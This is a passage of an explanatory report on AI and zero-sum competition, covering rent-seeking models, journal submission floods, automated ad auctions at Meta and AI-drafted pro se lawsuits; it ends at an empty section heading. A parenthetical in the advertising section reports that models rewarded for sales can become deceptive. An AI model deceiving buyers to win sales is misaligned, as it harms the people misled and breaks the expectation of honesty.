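# How much AI capability is spent on zero-sum competition

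## What a zero-sum contest is and what cheaper effort does to it

In economics, a contest is a situation in which several parties spend effort to win a prize, and more effort by one lowers the chances of the others. Examples include two firms advertising to the same buyers, the two sides of a lawsuit, and two hundred people applying for one job. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of this effort cheap. Language models draft complaints, cover letters and lobbying submissions in minutes, and automated systems bid for advertising space and trade shares. Cheaper effort lets a factory make more goods for the same money, but contestants for a fixed prize may simply produce more effort and end up no better off.

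A contest is *zero-sum* if what the winner gains equals what the others lose. This definition counts only the prize, and the total is negative once the resources used in competing are included. The American economist Gordon Tullock made this point in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Economists at the time treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers that left society as a whole no worse off. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) retells his objection using a firm that can win a monopoly worth $100 by investing $99. The firm will invest and make a profit of $1, but $99 of resources will have been used to win the monopoly. Theft also uses up resources, since thieves spend on stealing and their possible victims spend on protection.

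Anne Krueger coined the term *rent-seeking* in 1974, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. A rent is income above what its holder could earn elsewhere, and rent-seeking is spending resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, explains that transfers become social costs when people use up real resources to capture them. Krueger's main case was the import licence. Where a government handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, an owner could have good reason to build more plant while the existing plant stood partly idle, even if the total number of licences never changed. Krueger valued the rents in India at 7.3% of national income in 1964, and those from Turkey's import licences at about 15% of national product in 1968. She had no direct measure of what firms spent trying to capture these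 rents, and the data on AI has the same gap.

Economists use *dissipation* to mean the share of a prize's value that the contestants together use up in competing for it. In Tullock's monopoly example, it is 99%.

Few real contests are pure waste. A lawsuit may enforce a right, a trader's research may make a price more accurate, and a hacker's probing may lead someone to repair the software. An advertisement can tell buyers about a product they did not know and also take sales from a rival (the part of a firm's gain that comes from rivals is called *business stealing*). In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a contest in research and development. Most of the contests in which people now use AI fall somewhere between those two.

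### The Tullock model

Most of this literature builds on a model Tullock published in 1980. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains it as a raffle in which two people, Alan and Bob, buy tickets. Each ticket Alan buys makes Bob's tickets worth less.

Suppose n parties compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort x, in units that cost c apiece: pages, applications, hours of legal research. A party's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everybody's effort. If the others produce Y units between them, a party that produces x units can expect

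V · x / (x + Y) − c · x.

One more unit raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The party therefore keeps adding units until the value of that small gain, V · Y/(x + Y)², has fallen to the unit's cost c. When all the parties are alike, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting those into the condition and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V / (n²c).

Total spending is this effort times the number of parties times the cost of a unit, c. The c cancels out, leaving (n − 1)V/n.

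Suppose two parties compete for a $100 prize. When a unit of effort costs $1, each party produces 25 units, and together they spend $50. One more unit would raise a party's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth the dollar it costs. Each party has an even chance of winning, so it expects to receive $50 and net $25 after its spending. If AI cuts the cost of a unit to 10 cents, each party produces 250 units, but together they still spend $50 and the odds are still even.

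If both had stayed at 25 units, each would have spent $2.50 and kept $47.50. But a party whose rival stays at 25 does best with about 133 units. The best response to 133 is about 232, and the best response to 232 is about 250, where the increases stop.

The cost drops out of the calculation because the odds depend only on the ratio between the parties' efforts, which means effort can be measured in dollars. If the price of a page falls for everyone, each dollar buys more pages, but the contest in dollars is unchanged.

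The model in *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) has the same property as the raffle formula. Contestants pay for each try at producing something good, stop when they are satisfied, and submit one result; the best one wins. With two contestants, a $100 prize and tries at $1, each holds out for a result that comes up once in 50 tries. Each spends $50 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. At 10 cents a try, they hold out for a result that comes up once in 500 tries, and their average total spending is still $100. This holds only if tries are unlimited. If a rule allowed each contestant only 20, no one could spend more than $20 at the old price or $2 at the new one, and the cheaper technology would save them money.

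### The cost to whoever reads it

*Screening cost* is what recipients such as courts, agencies, employers and insurers spend on reading and sorting what contestants send. If it is 5 cents a unit in the raffle example, AI raises the reader's bill from $2.50 for 50 units to $25 for 500. The contestants' own budgets stay the same, so measuring only their spending would miss this increase.

Academic publishing has good figures on this because journals count their submissions, which have grown faster than the supply of referees. Lawford (2026) collects the figures in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the increase was in manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without sending to referees. The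 preprint repository arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years before, and from 1 October it limited each submitter to two a month. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) describes how, since ChatGPT, competition has risen sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, and on the crowdsourcing site Freelancer, and how evaluation has become slow and costly.

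None of these increases is close to tenfold. Writing is only part of the work of producing a paper, and gathering data and running experiments have not become easier at the same rate. Before-and-after counts also include the effects of other changes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60.4% in one year, but that figure alone cannot separate AI from other reasons to apply. The *Organization Science* figures are stronger evidence because the growth is in the AI-written manuscripts.

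Extra submissions also make other contestants wait longer. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models a journal as a queue in which the delay is one divided by the spare capacity. Suppose a journal can handle 100 papers a year and receives 70 genuine ones and 20 junk ones. Its spare capacity is 10 papers a year, so the delay is a tenth of a year. Five more junk papers halve the spare capacity and double the delay, until some genuine authors give up and submit elsewhere. The journal can counter this by using AI to review faster or filter out junk. But if that also makes the journal more attractive, new submissions can take up part of the added capacity, and the delay may not fall.

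Readers can also limit how many papers each author submits. Lawford considers an author who may submit only two manuscripts, with the value of each manuscript spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the author has ten to choose from, the best two average about 0.86; with a hundred, they average about 0.985. So under a quota, making papers easier to produce improves the submissions without adding to their number. This works only if authors can tell which of their manuscripts are good. Lawford cites evidence that they can from a machine-learning conference, where authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. A submission fee also reduces the number of submissions, but it can exclude the authors least able to afford it.

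### The adoption dilemma

So far both parties have had AI at once. Suppose instead that each decides whether to pay a fee f for a tool that cuts its unit cost from $1 to 10 cents, and sees the other's choice before setting its effort. According to Corchón's survey, when two parties have unequal costs, each one's chance of winning is the other's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs.

If only party A adopts, it wins with probability 1/1.1, or 91%. Each party spends $8.26. Party A produces about 83 units and nets about $82.60 before the fee, while party B produces about 8 units and nets about 80 cents.

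| Who uses AI | Units produced | Spent on effort | A nets | B nets | Reader pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Only A | 91 | $16.53 | $82.64 − f | $0.83 | $4.55 |
| Both | 500 | $50.00 | $25.00 − f | $25.00 − f | $25.00 |

If A has not adopted the tool, adopting it raises B's payoff from $25 to $82.64, a gain of $57.64 before the fee. If A has adopted it, adopting raises B's payoff from $0.83 to $25, a gain of $24.17. If the fee is below about $24, B therefore does better to adopt whether or not A does, and the same holds for A, so adoption is a dominant strategy for each. Both adopt, the odds return to even, and each party is poorer than at the start by the amount of the fee. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the seller of the tool collects both fees. If the fee is between about $24 and $58, one party adopts and the other does better to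 stay out.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, its *principal*. An agent has *direct alignment* if it does exactly what its principal wants. If A and B each used an agent with direct alignment, the outcome in the bottom row of the table would still occur. *Social alignment* is a separate condition, which requires a system's effects on everyone, including third parties, to be acceptable. In the bottom row, both principals lose the fee, and a reader who made no choice loses $22.50.

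In *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, Wang (2025) reaches a similar result for research assistants competing for a fixed number of doctoral places. When AI makes all of them more productive, there are more strong applications, so any given application is less likely to succeed. The assistants can end up worse off despite producing more. This result is also theoretical, with no data on actual admissions.

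When only one party adopts, as in the middle row of the table, spending on effort falls from $50 to $16.53, because the weaker party largely gives up and the stronger one does not need to try as hard. For any fee below about $33, the two parties together are richer in this case than if neither or both adopt. The second adoption brings back the waste, but it also restores the even odds. The raffle leaves out merit, and most people would see some value in restoring the odds if B had the better legal case or qualifications.

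### What raises spending and what lowers it

Total spending rises in proportion to the prize. It also rises with the number of contestants: two use up half of the prize, five use up 80% and ten use up 90%. The cost of a unit of effort, c, doesn't affect how many people take part, because each contestant nets V/n² whatever c is. In Corchón's version with free entry, people join until V/n² falls to what they could earn by doing something productive instead. If they could earn $25, a $100 prize draws two contestants. If they could earn $4, it draws five, who spend $80 in total. AI that cuts preparation from a week to an evening reduces the earnings people give up to take part, so more of them enter. This may be the most important way AI increases the waste.

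*Decisiveness*, the exponent on effort in the model, is how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. In the raffle, where the exponent is 1, two parties together spend half the value of the prize. They spend a quarter at 0.5 and nothing at 0, where effort makes no difference. The two-party formula holds up to an exponent of 2, where they spend the prize's full value. AI could raise decisiveness by helping judges pick up smaller differences between entries. It could also lower it if, as Wang argues, polish is weaker evidence about the person who submitted the work once AI can polish routine work.

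Some research funders now draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold. This seems to make the contest less decisive, but it can also increase total effort. Valvassori Bolgè shows that in a large contest where the organiser can observe effort, a threshold with a lottery above it is the rule that brings out the most total effort, because it attracts people who would have stayed away from a contest that only the very best could win.

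Unequal costs lower spending, as the case of the single adopter showed, and with three or more parties they can also drive some out of the contest. If two of three rivals cut their unit cost to 10 cents, the third competes only if its own unit cost is below 20 cents. At $1, it produces nothing. The two adopters then spend $50 in total, compared with about $67 when all three competed.

### Where the model stops short

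Observed spending on rent-seeking is often small relative to the prize, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox, yet subjects in laboratory experiments often spend more than the theory predicts. Dickson and co-authors suggest that both findings could hold if each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, because people would then compete proportionally harder for small prizes than for large ones. Whether or not this explanation is right, multiplying the value of a prize by (n − 1)/n gives a poor estimate of what people actually spend.

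For c to cancel, the odds must also depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Corchón lists other formulas in which the odds depend on the difference in effort. Under these, a ten-page lead helps as much when both sides have filed a thousand pages as when both have filed twenty, and a lower price per page can change the total bill.

The raffle also has a fixed prize and produces nothing useful. Suppose instead that each unit of effort adds 5 cents to the prize. If units cost 10 cents to make, the two parties now make 500 each, which raises the prize from $100 to $150, and they spend $100 in total. Each nets $25, as before, because the extra spending cancels the growth in the prize. Now suppose that the benefit goes to outsiders, as when a lawsuit clarifies the law for everyone. In the main example, cheaper effort adds 450 units at no extra expense to the contestants. At 5 cents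 each to read, those units cost the reader $22.50. If each were worth 8 cents to the public, the total benefit would be $36, and cheaper effort would be a gain overall. With contestants' spending unchanged, cheaper effort is a gain if the extra material is worth more to others than it costs to screen. The answer will differ between a spam email and a report of a software flaw.

The parties in the raffle also cannot settle, though real litigants often do. Fighting leaves each party with $25 of the $100, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $25. AI still affects the terms of a settlement. If only A has the tool, A has no reason to accept less than about $82.60, and B should take any offer above 80 cents. Money then moves from B to A without any extra filings, so a count of filings would miss it.

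## Advertising auctions and automated bidding

When someone opens a social media app or types a search, the platform sells an ad space while the page loads. Showing one ad to one person once is called an *impression*. Several firms usually want the same impression and only one gets it, so each sale is a contest, and a large platform holds billions of them a day.

To choose an ad to show someone, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first uses a system called Andromeda to cut the available ads to a short list. Other models then estimate how likely the person is to click on each ad and to *convert*, meaning to buy something or take some other step the advertiser wants. The bids depend on those estimates, and an auction picks the winner.

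Suppose two shoe shops compete for an impression, and the models predict that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a sale. Shop A earns $40 on a sale and shop B earns $30, so the impression is worth 4 cents to A and 3 cents to B. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so shop A gets the impression for 3 cents.

Those 3 cents only move from the shop to the platform, whereas the effort in the raffle model is used up, like a lawyer's hours in a lawsuit. The contest itself uses up computing, staff time, the work of making ads and the time of the people who see them. The platform's revenue is also a prize, like the monopoly profit in Tullock's example, and platforms spend heavily to win it.

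### Who the AI works for

In the 2000s advertisers mostly set their own bids. With automated bidding, a shop gives the platform a daily budget, say $1,000, and a goal, such as getting the most sales. If the software starts at $25 per sale, it bids 2.5 cents for an impression with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a sale. If bidding at that rate would use up the budget by mid-afternoon, it lowers the bids. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) reports that over 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in 2023. They accounted for 60% of ad spending, according to later slides by Bergemann and colleagues. The British competition regulator found in 2020 that 90% to 100% of UK advertisers on Facebook used the default automated bidding, which did not let them set a maximum bid.

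An automated bidder is an AI agent that acts for the advertiser but belongs to the platform the advertiser pays. The regulator thought that a platform making choices for its customers should act in their interest. Advertisers have trouble checking whether it does, because the platform also holds the data on who saw the ad and what they did next.

Other AI tools serve the advertiser more plainly. On its July earnings call Meta (2026) said that over 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI tools for making ads. Its Advantage+ products, which automate a campaign from end to end, were bringing in revenue at a rate of over $75 billion a year, close to a third of Meta's ad revenue. (Models rewarded for sales can become deceptive, as experiments described later in the report found.)

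The people who see the ads have the least AI capability, and Meta runs the tools meant for them. Instagram users can now write instructions to adjust what the app recommends, and the company plans shopping agents that search its advertisers' catalogues.

### What Meta spends

Meta's largest ad model, GEM, takes too much computation to run each time someone opens an app, so Meta uses it to train smaller models, which make the predictions. On its January call, Meta (2026) said that in the last quarter of 2025 it had doubled the number of chips (GPUs) it used to train GEM. The extra GPUs, together with a new design that processes longer histories of each user's behaviour, raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by more than 1%. A new model for the final prediction step raised Instagram's conversion rate by 3%.

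The reported gains have since grown. Meta said that GEM and other changes to its ad models raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, gives the company's October figures, an 18.9% rise in conversions and a 12% rise in click-through rates, and says the model was trained on thousands of GPUs. These are Meta's own measurements, and most of them combine several changes, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of the extra GPUs. The figures also don't show how many of the added conversions came at the expense of other firms.

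The table shows Meta's advertising results and capital spending over the same period. For the third quarter of 2026, the advertising figures are from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), and capital spending is from Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Changes are from a year earlier.

| Quarter | Ad revenue | Ads shown | Price per ad | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
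| Q4 2025 | $58.1 billion | +18% | +6% | $22.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $59.4 billion | +14% | +12% | $31.1 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $63.1 billion | +10% | +14% | $34.9 billion |

Growth has shifted from showing more ads to charging more for each. Meta attributes the higher price in the second quarter to better-performing ads, a stronger economy and exchange rates. If an ad converts 15.7% more often and costs 12% more, the advertiser pays only about 3% less for each conversion. This comparison is rough because the two percentages have different baselines, but it fits what one would expect when all bidders get better predictions at once, which is that they raise their bids and pass most of the gain to the platform.

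The last column includes spending on things other than advertising. Gerut reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Ads bring in nearly 98% of the company's revenue, but *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) estimates that most of the new capacity goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that trains its frontier models. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that a substantial amount of the company's computing went towards training models "to be a leading lab".

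The same analysts believe Meta sees room to make its ad recommendation systems more than ten times as complex, which would take more computing to train and run them. It is also becoming harder to separate the computing used for ads from the computing used to recommend posts. In late 2025 Zuckerberg described the company as running three giant transformers (the type of neural network behind language models), one each for Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations, and Meta was already working to merge them (Meta 2025). By mid-2026 it was using language models to choose ads and developing models meant to recommend posts and ads together. Meta does not publish how its computing is split between the two, and for a merged system any split would depend partly on accounting choices. Its accounts are therefore of limited use for estimating the share of all AI use that goes to contests.

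### Where the extra sales come from

An ad can inform buyers, take business from rivals, or enlarge the market, and one sale may involve more than one of these effects. Suppose an ad leads someone to buy shoes from shop A instead of shop B at the same price, and the pair from A is worth $5 more to them. If each shop earns $20 a pair, A's gain cancels B's loss. The buyer's $5 is the only net benefit, so the ad was worth making for society only if the resources it used cost less than $5.

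Searches for a firm's own name are a good test of whether search ads bring in extra visitors, because the firm's free link usually appears just below its ad. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and MSN but kept them on Google for comparison. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links, so eBay had been paying almost entirely for visitors who would have come anyway.

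The same researchers then switched off eBay's other search ads on Google in roughly 30% of US media markets, chosen at random. Sales there fell by less than 1%, and the implied return on the ad spending was about −63%. People who were new to eBay or seldom used it did buy more when they saw the ads, which is consistent with the ads informing them. But eBay spent most of the money on ads clicked by frequent customers, who bought just as much without them.

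eBay's name was famous and few rivals were bidding on it. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, used experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing that covered thousands of brands. Where no rival was bidding, a brand's own ad raised its traffic by 1% to 4%. Where rivals were bidding and the brand did not, they took 18% to 42% of its clicks. With the brand's own ad in the top position, they took only 1% to 5%. This is close to the adoption dilemma. A brand with rivals on its name has good reason to pay for its own customers, and if everyone stopped bidding on everyone else's name, nearly all the clicks would go where they were going anyway.

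However, an experiment that tracked customers rather than clicks found much less stealing. *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* (Golden and Horton, 2021) studied a company that suspended its Google search ads in randomly chosen US markets. The company later merged with its closest competitor, which made both firms' records available. Suspending the ads lost the company customers, but only 63% as many as a non-experimental estimate had suggested. The effect on the competitor was small, even for searches on the company's own name, where the two firms were almost the only bidders. This is only one pair of firms, but it is a reason not to read the Bing percentages as lost sales. Some people who click on a rival's ad presumably go back and find the shop they were looking for.

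Ads can help competitors. *Display Advertising's Competitive Spillovers to Consumer Search* (Lewis and Nguyen, 2015) found that display ads on Yahoo's front page raised searches for the advertised brand by 30% to 45% and searches for competing brands by up to 23%.

Few studies measure both how much advertising takes sales from rivals and how much it expands the market, using data from the same market. *Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2019) measures both for television ads for statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Sinkinson and Starc separated the effect of the ads from other causes by using the fact that political campaigns buy up airtime before elections and push out other advertisers. A firm's revenue rose by 0.76% when it ran 10% more ads and fell by 0.55% when its rivals ran 10% more. For two firms of equal size, that would mean about 72% of what one gains from advertising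 is the other's loss. A 10% rise in advertising for the whole category also raised the revenue of unadvertised drugs by 0.2%. Most of the effect came from new patients rather than people switching drugs, so the firms were competing mainly for new patients.

All of this evidence predates GEM and the use of language models to choose ads. The share of stolen sales also varies so much between markets, from almost none in the merger experiment to well over half for statins, that no single figure would apply to Meta's $63 billion a quarter.

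### Automated bidding and product prices

Bergemann and colleagues study what happens to the prices of advertisers' products when a platform takes over the bidding.

In their model, several sellers each offer one product that costs nothing to make. Some consumers shop on the platform, and the rest are loyal customers who see only one seller's own shop or website. The platform knows what every consumer would pay for every product and shows each shopper a single personalised offer. Shoppers can also look up the prices that sellers post elsewhere, so a personalised price can't be higher than the seller's posted price.

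The paper compares two ways of selling the ad space. In a *data-augmented auction*, sellers submit rules for their bids and prices, and the platform applies the rules using data the sellers never see. In a *managed campaign*, a seller pays a fixed fee, which amounts to an advertising budget, and sets only its posted price. The platform chooses which product each shopper sees and at what price. Both methods match each shopper with the product they value most, and the shopper pays the lower of their full valuation and the posted price.

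This gives sellers a reason to raise their posted prices. If a shopper would pay $90 and the posted price is $50, the personalised offer can't go above $50. Raising the posted price to $60 brings in another $10 from that shopper, though it also loses some loyal customers who would have paid $50 but not $60.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two sellers, a share λ of consumers shop on the platform, and valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Writing the posted price p as a fraction of $100, the equilibrium conditions become

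managed campaign: (1 − λ)(1 − 2p) + λ(1 − p²) = 0

auction: (1 − λ)(1 − 2p) + λ(1 − p)² = 0.

The first term is the effect of a slightly higher price on revenue from loyal customers. It is zero at $50, the price a seller would charge without the platform, and negative above that. The second term is the extra revenue from shoppers. In a managed campaign, a higher posted price raises revenue from every shopper who values their favourite product above that price. In the auction, a higher posted price also makes the seller's own shop a worse alternative for shoppers, so rivals can charge those shoppers more and will bid more for them. The seller gains only from shoppers who prefer its product to the rival's by more than the posted price.

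The table gives the results when half of all consumers shop on the platform. A buyer's surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Without the platform, every consumer is assumed to see one seller.

| | No platform | Auction | Managed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | $50.00 | $58.58 | $73.21 |
| Loyal customers who buy | 50% | 41% | 27% |
| Surplus per loyal customer | $12.50 | $8.58 | $3.59 |
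| Surplus per platform shopper | $12.50 | $14.79 | $6.54 |
| Total gain per consumer, all parties | $37.50 | $49.75 | $44.94 |

Loyal customers lose under both methods, although they never see an ad. Under the managed campaign, the platform's shoppers lose as well. The platform can set a high fee, so the sellers do not keep what the buyers lose. If a seller refuses to join, the platform offers its customers the next-best product and cuts that product's price as far as needed to win them, even to zero. Each seller pays the fee to avoid this, much as in the adoption dilemma.

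Bergemann and colleagues also test two restrictions on the platform. The first bars it from basing its personalised prices on the sellers' posted prices. Sellers can then win shoppers back by cutting prices, so posted prices fall and consumers are better off. The second lets the platform use only each shopper's ranking of the products, not how much they would pay. Consumers gain from this too, but some low-value shoppers no longer buy, and total welfare on the platform can fall.

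The model has a single platform that knows everyone's valuations exactly, which exaggerates the platform's power. Openly personalised prices are also uncommon, but in the paper's broader interpretation, platforms steer people towards different products from a seller's range, which can have a similar effect. The prediction that automated bidding raises prices outside the platform still needs to be tested with market data.

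### Whether better matching reduces the waste

Many people in advertising would say that better AI makes this contest less wasteful, since fewer people see ads for things they don't want. In the shoe shop example, suppose better models can tell that half of the people have a 2 in 1,000 chance of buying from A and no chance of buying from B, and that the other half are the reverse. Each shop then bids only for its own half, so the shops stop bidding against each other, and sales double from one to two per 1,000 impressions. Some evidence of this kind comes from Meta, which says that in the second half of 2025, moving ads between Facebook users and sessions raised revenue nearly four times as much as showing more ads did.

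But this example assumes that the ads cause the sales. A model trained to predict purchases will also pick out people who were going to buy anyway, and eBay's ads on its own name reached exactly those people. Meta now sells a feature that targets conversions that would not have happened without the ad. In January it said the latest version produced 24% more of these than its standard method, which suggests the standard method had been missing many of them. Revenue through the feature was running at several billion dollars a year, while Meta's ad revenue for that quarter alone was $58.1 billion.

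Even a sale that an ad caused may have been taken from a rival. On the July call, Meta said that purchases from Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, rose by 13% after the brand adopted Advantage+. That 13% includes any customers who would otherwise have bought from another clothing shop. An experiment that randomises one advertiser's ads can't distinguish these customers from people who wouldn't otherwise have bought clothes, unless the researchers also have competitors' records, as Golden and Horton did.

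Even when better matching creates value, buyers may not receive it. In the two-seller case of the pricing model, total gains rise from $37.50 per consumer without the platform to $44.94 with managed campaigns, before computing costs, while the average buyer's surplus falls from $12.50 to about $5. Better matching has also not reduced the number of ads people see. Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because it had more users and they spent longer on its apps.

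## Lawsuits and complaints drafted with AI

Courts can't easily add judges to meet higher demand. In the US, only Congress can create federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, more people will file them and compete for roughly the same amount of judges' time.

People who sue without a lawyer file *pro se*. In a federal civil case they pay a $405 fee, unless the court waives it, and file a complaint. The complaint must show that the court has the power to hear the case, name the law the claim rests on, and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Otherwise the judge may dismiss it. If the case continues, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and both file motions, which are requests for a ruling from the judge.

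A chatbot can draft a complaint in minutes and answer the other side's motions just as fast, but it can't supply evidence the plaintiff doesn't have or question a witness at trial. TechSpot reports that Donald Sauve, from Minnesota, sued a state judge, his former wife, and her lawyer. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he filed again with help from ChatGPT and Claude, this time with a typed complaint and 50 additional filings.

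### How many more people are suing

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The pro se share stayed near 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. In a second federal database, the 2025 share is 19.9%, but earlier shares are also higher, so the rise is similar.

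Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number who sued without a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. Lawyers did not bring fewer cases, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs had not dropped their lawyers.

Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had filed them pro se before AI. The pro se share rose sharply in types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in types where it was rare, such as patents, product liability and insurance. The federal courts publish blank complaint forms for case types that make up 63% of the first group and none of the second. This fits the idea that AI helps most where the complaint follows a formula.

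The largest local increase was in Vermont, where pro se cases went from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the new plaintiffs were immigration applicants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one guide recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to polish them. If the agency has a fixed number of officers, an order that moves one applicant up the queue makes people who don't sue wait longer, even if that applicant is right that two years is too long. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, and all but six states had more pro se cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

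The table gives Shah and Levy's main figures. In the last column, the filing figures are for fiscal 2025, the docket figures are for the second quarter of 2025, and the outcomes are averages for the years since AI arrived. The outcomes cover only cases that closed within 180 days.

| | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pro se cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Pro se share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
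| Docket entries per pro se case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per represented case, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Pro se cases that a judge dismissed | 60% | 63% |
| Pro se cases that settled | 20% | 23% |
| Pro se cases lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se cases won | under 1% | under 1% |

A docket is the court's log of everything the parties file and the judge orders. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to the cases. They found that by mid-2025, pro se cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of cases had risen by about 87% and entries per case by 38%, which compound to the 158% increase.

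Entries in cases with lawyers rose by 23%, probably because lawyers use AI too. Shah and Levy see a possible arms race, with each side filing more and the judge reading it all. But they count entries by case, not by party, so their data can't show whether defendants are filing more in response to pro se plaintiffs.

### How much of it AI wrote

To test whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy took a random sample of 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The last figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, and it underrepresents pro se complaints because the people who upload documents to the archive are mostly lawyers,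 journalists and researchers. If pro se plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

State courts handle over 90% of US civil cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reported results from four of these courts. Among the complaints researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share in San Francisco was also over a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, which notes that these figures exclude debt-collection suits.

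The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard phrases, which makes AI text harder to detect. To calibrate their detectors, the researchers collected filings that almost certainly involved AI because judges had found fictitious citations in them. They then estimated how many new complaints were more similar to those filings than to complaints from before ChatGPT. This method may miss people who use AI carefully, since those who file invented citations usually haven't checked or rewritten the chatbot's text. The researchers call their estimates conservative.

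A detector threshold that works on one set of texts may not work on another. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of human-written passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), then applied them to passages of 10 tokens. One detector wrongly flagged 29% of the shorter human-written passages, and another flagged 1%. Complaints are much longer than 10 tokens, but a detector can also behave differently on different kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector was reacting to page templates. Standard legal wording could cause the same problem.

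A detector's results can be corrected if its error rates are known:

share written with AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate).

In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram's false-positive rate was about 0.1%. It flagged 18% of complaints, which implies that the true share written with AI is about 20% if Pangram catches 90% of them, or about 36% if it catches only half. Missed AI text therefore matters more here than false alarms, and it is harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also had this problem with Pangram. Old essays showed that it rarely flagged human writing, but the researchers could not count the misses because nobody knew which of the new essays involved AI.

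Shah and Levy's test on old complaints is also weak evidence of how often Pangram wrongly flags pro se plaintiffs whose first language isn't English, because those complaints came largely from lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers.

### Whether AI brought the new cases

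Even a perfect detector would only show that people draft with AI, and some of them would have sued anyway. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect of GPT-4" on filing. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with.

Georgetown Law's reply proposes two other causes. One is household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. But people sued over debts are defendants, and the growth was in plaintiffs. Hard times could still lead more people to sue an employer or a lender. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that pro se filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. They rose by 52% between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

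The other proposed cause is weaker federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost most of its lawyers. This may have led some people to bring their own suits in 2025, but the pro se share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, though none of these studies can show how much.

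### Who files and how the cases end

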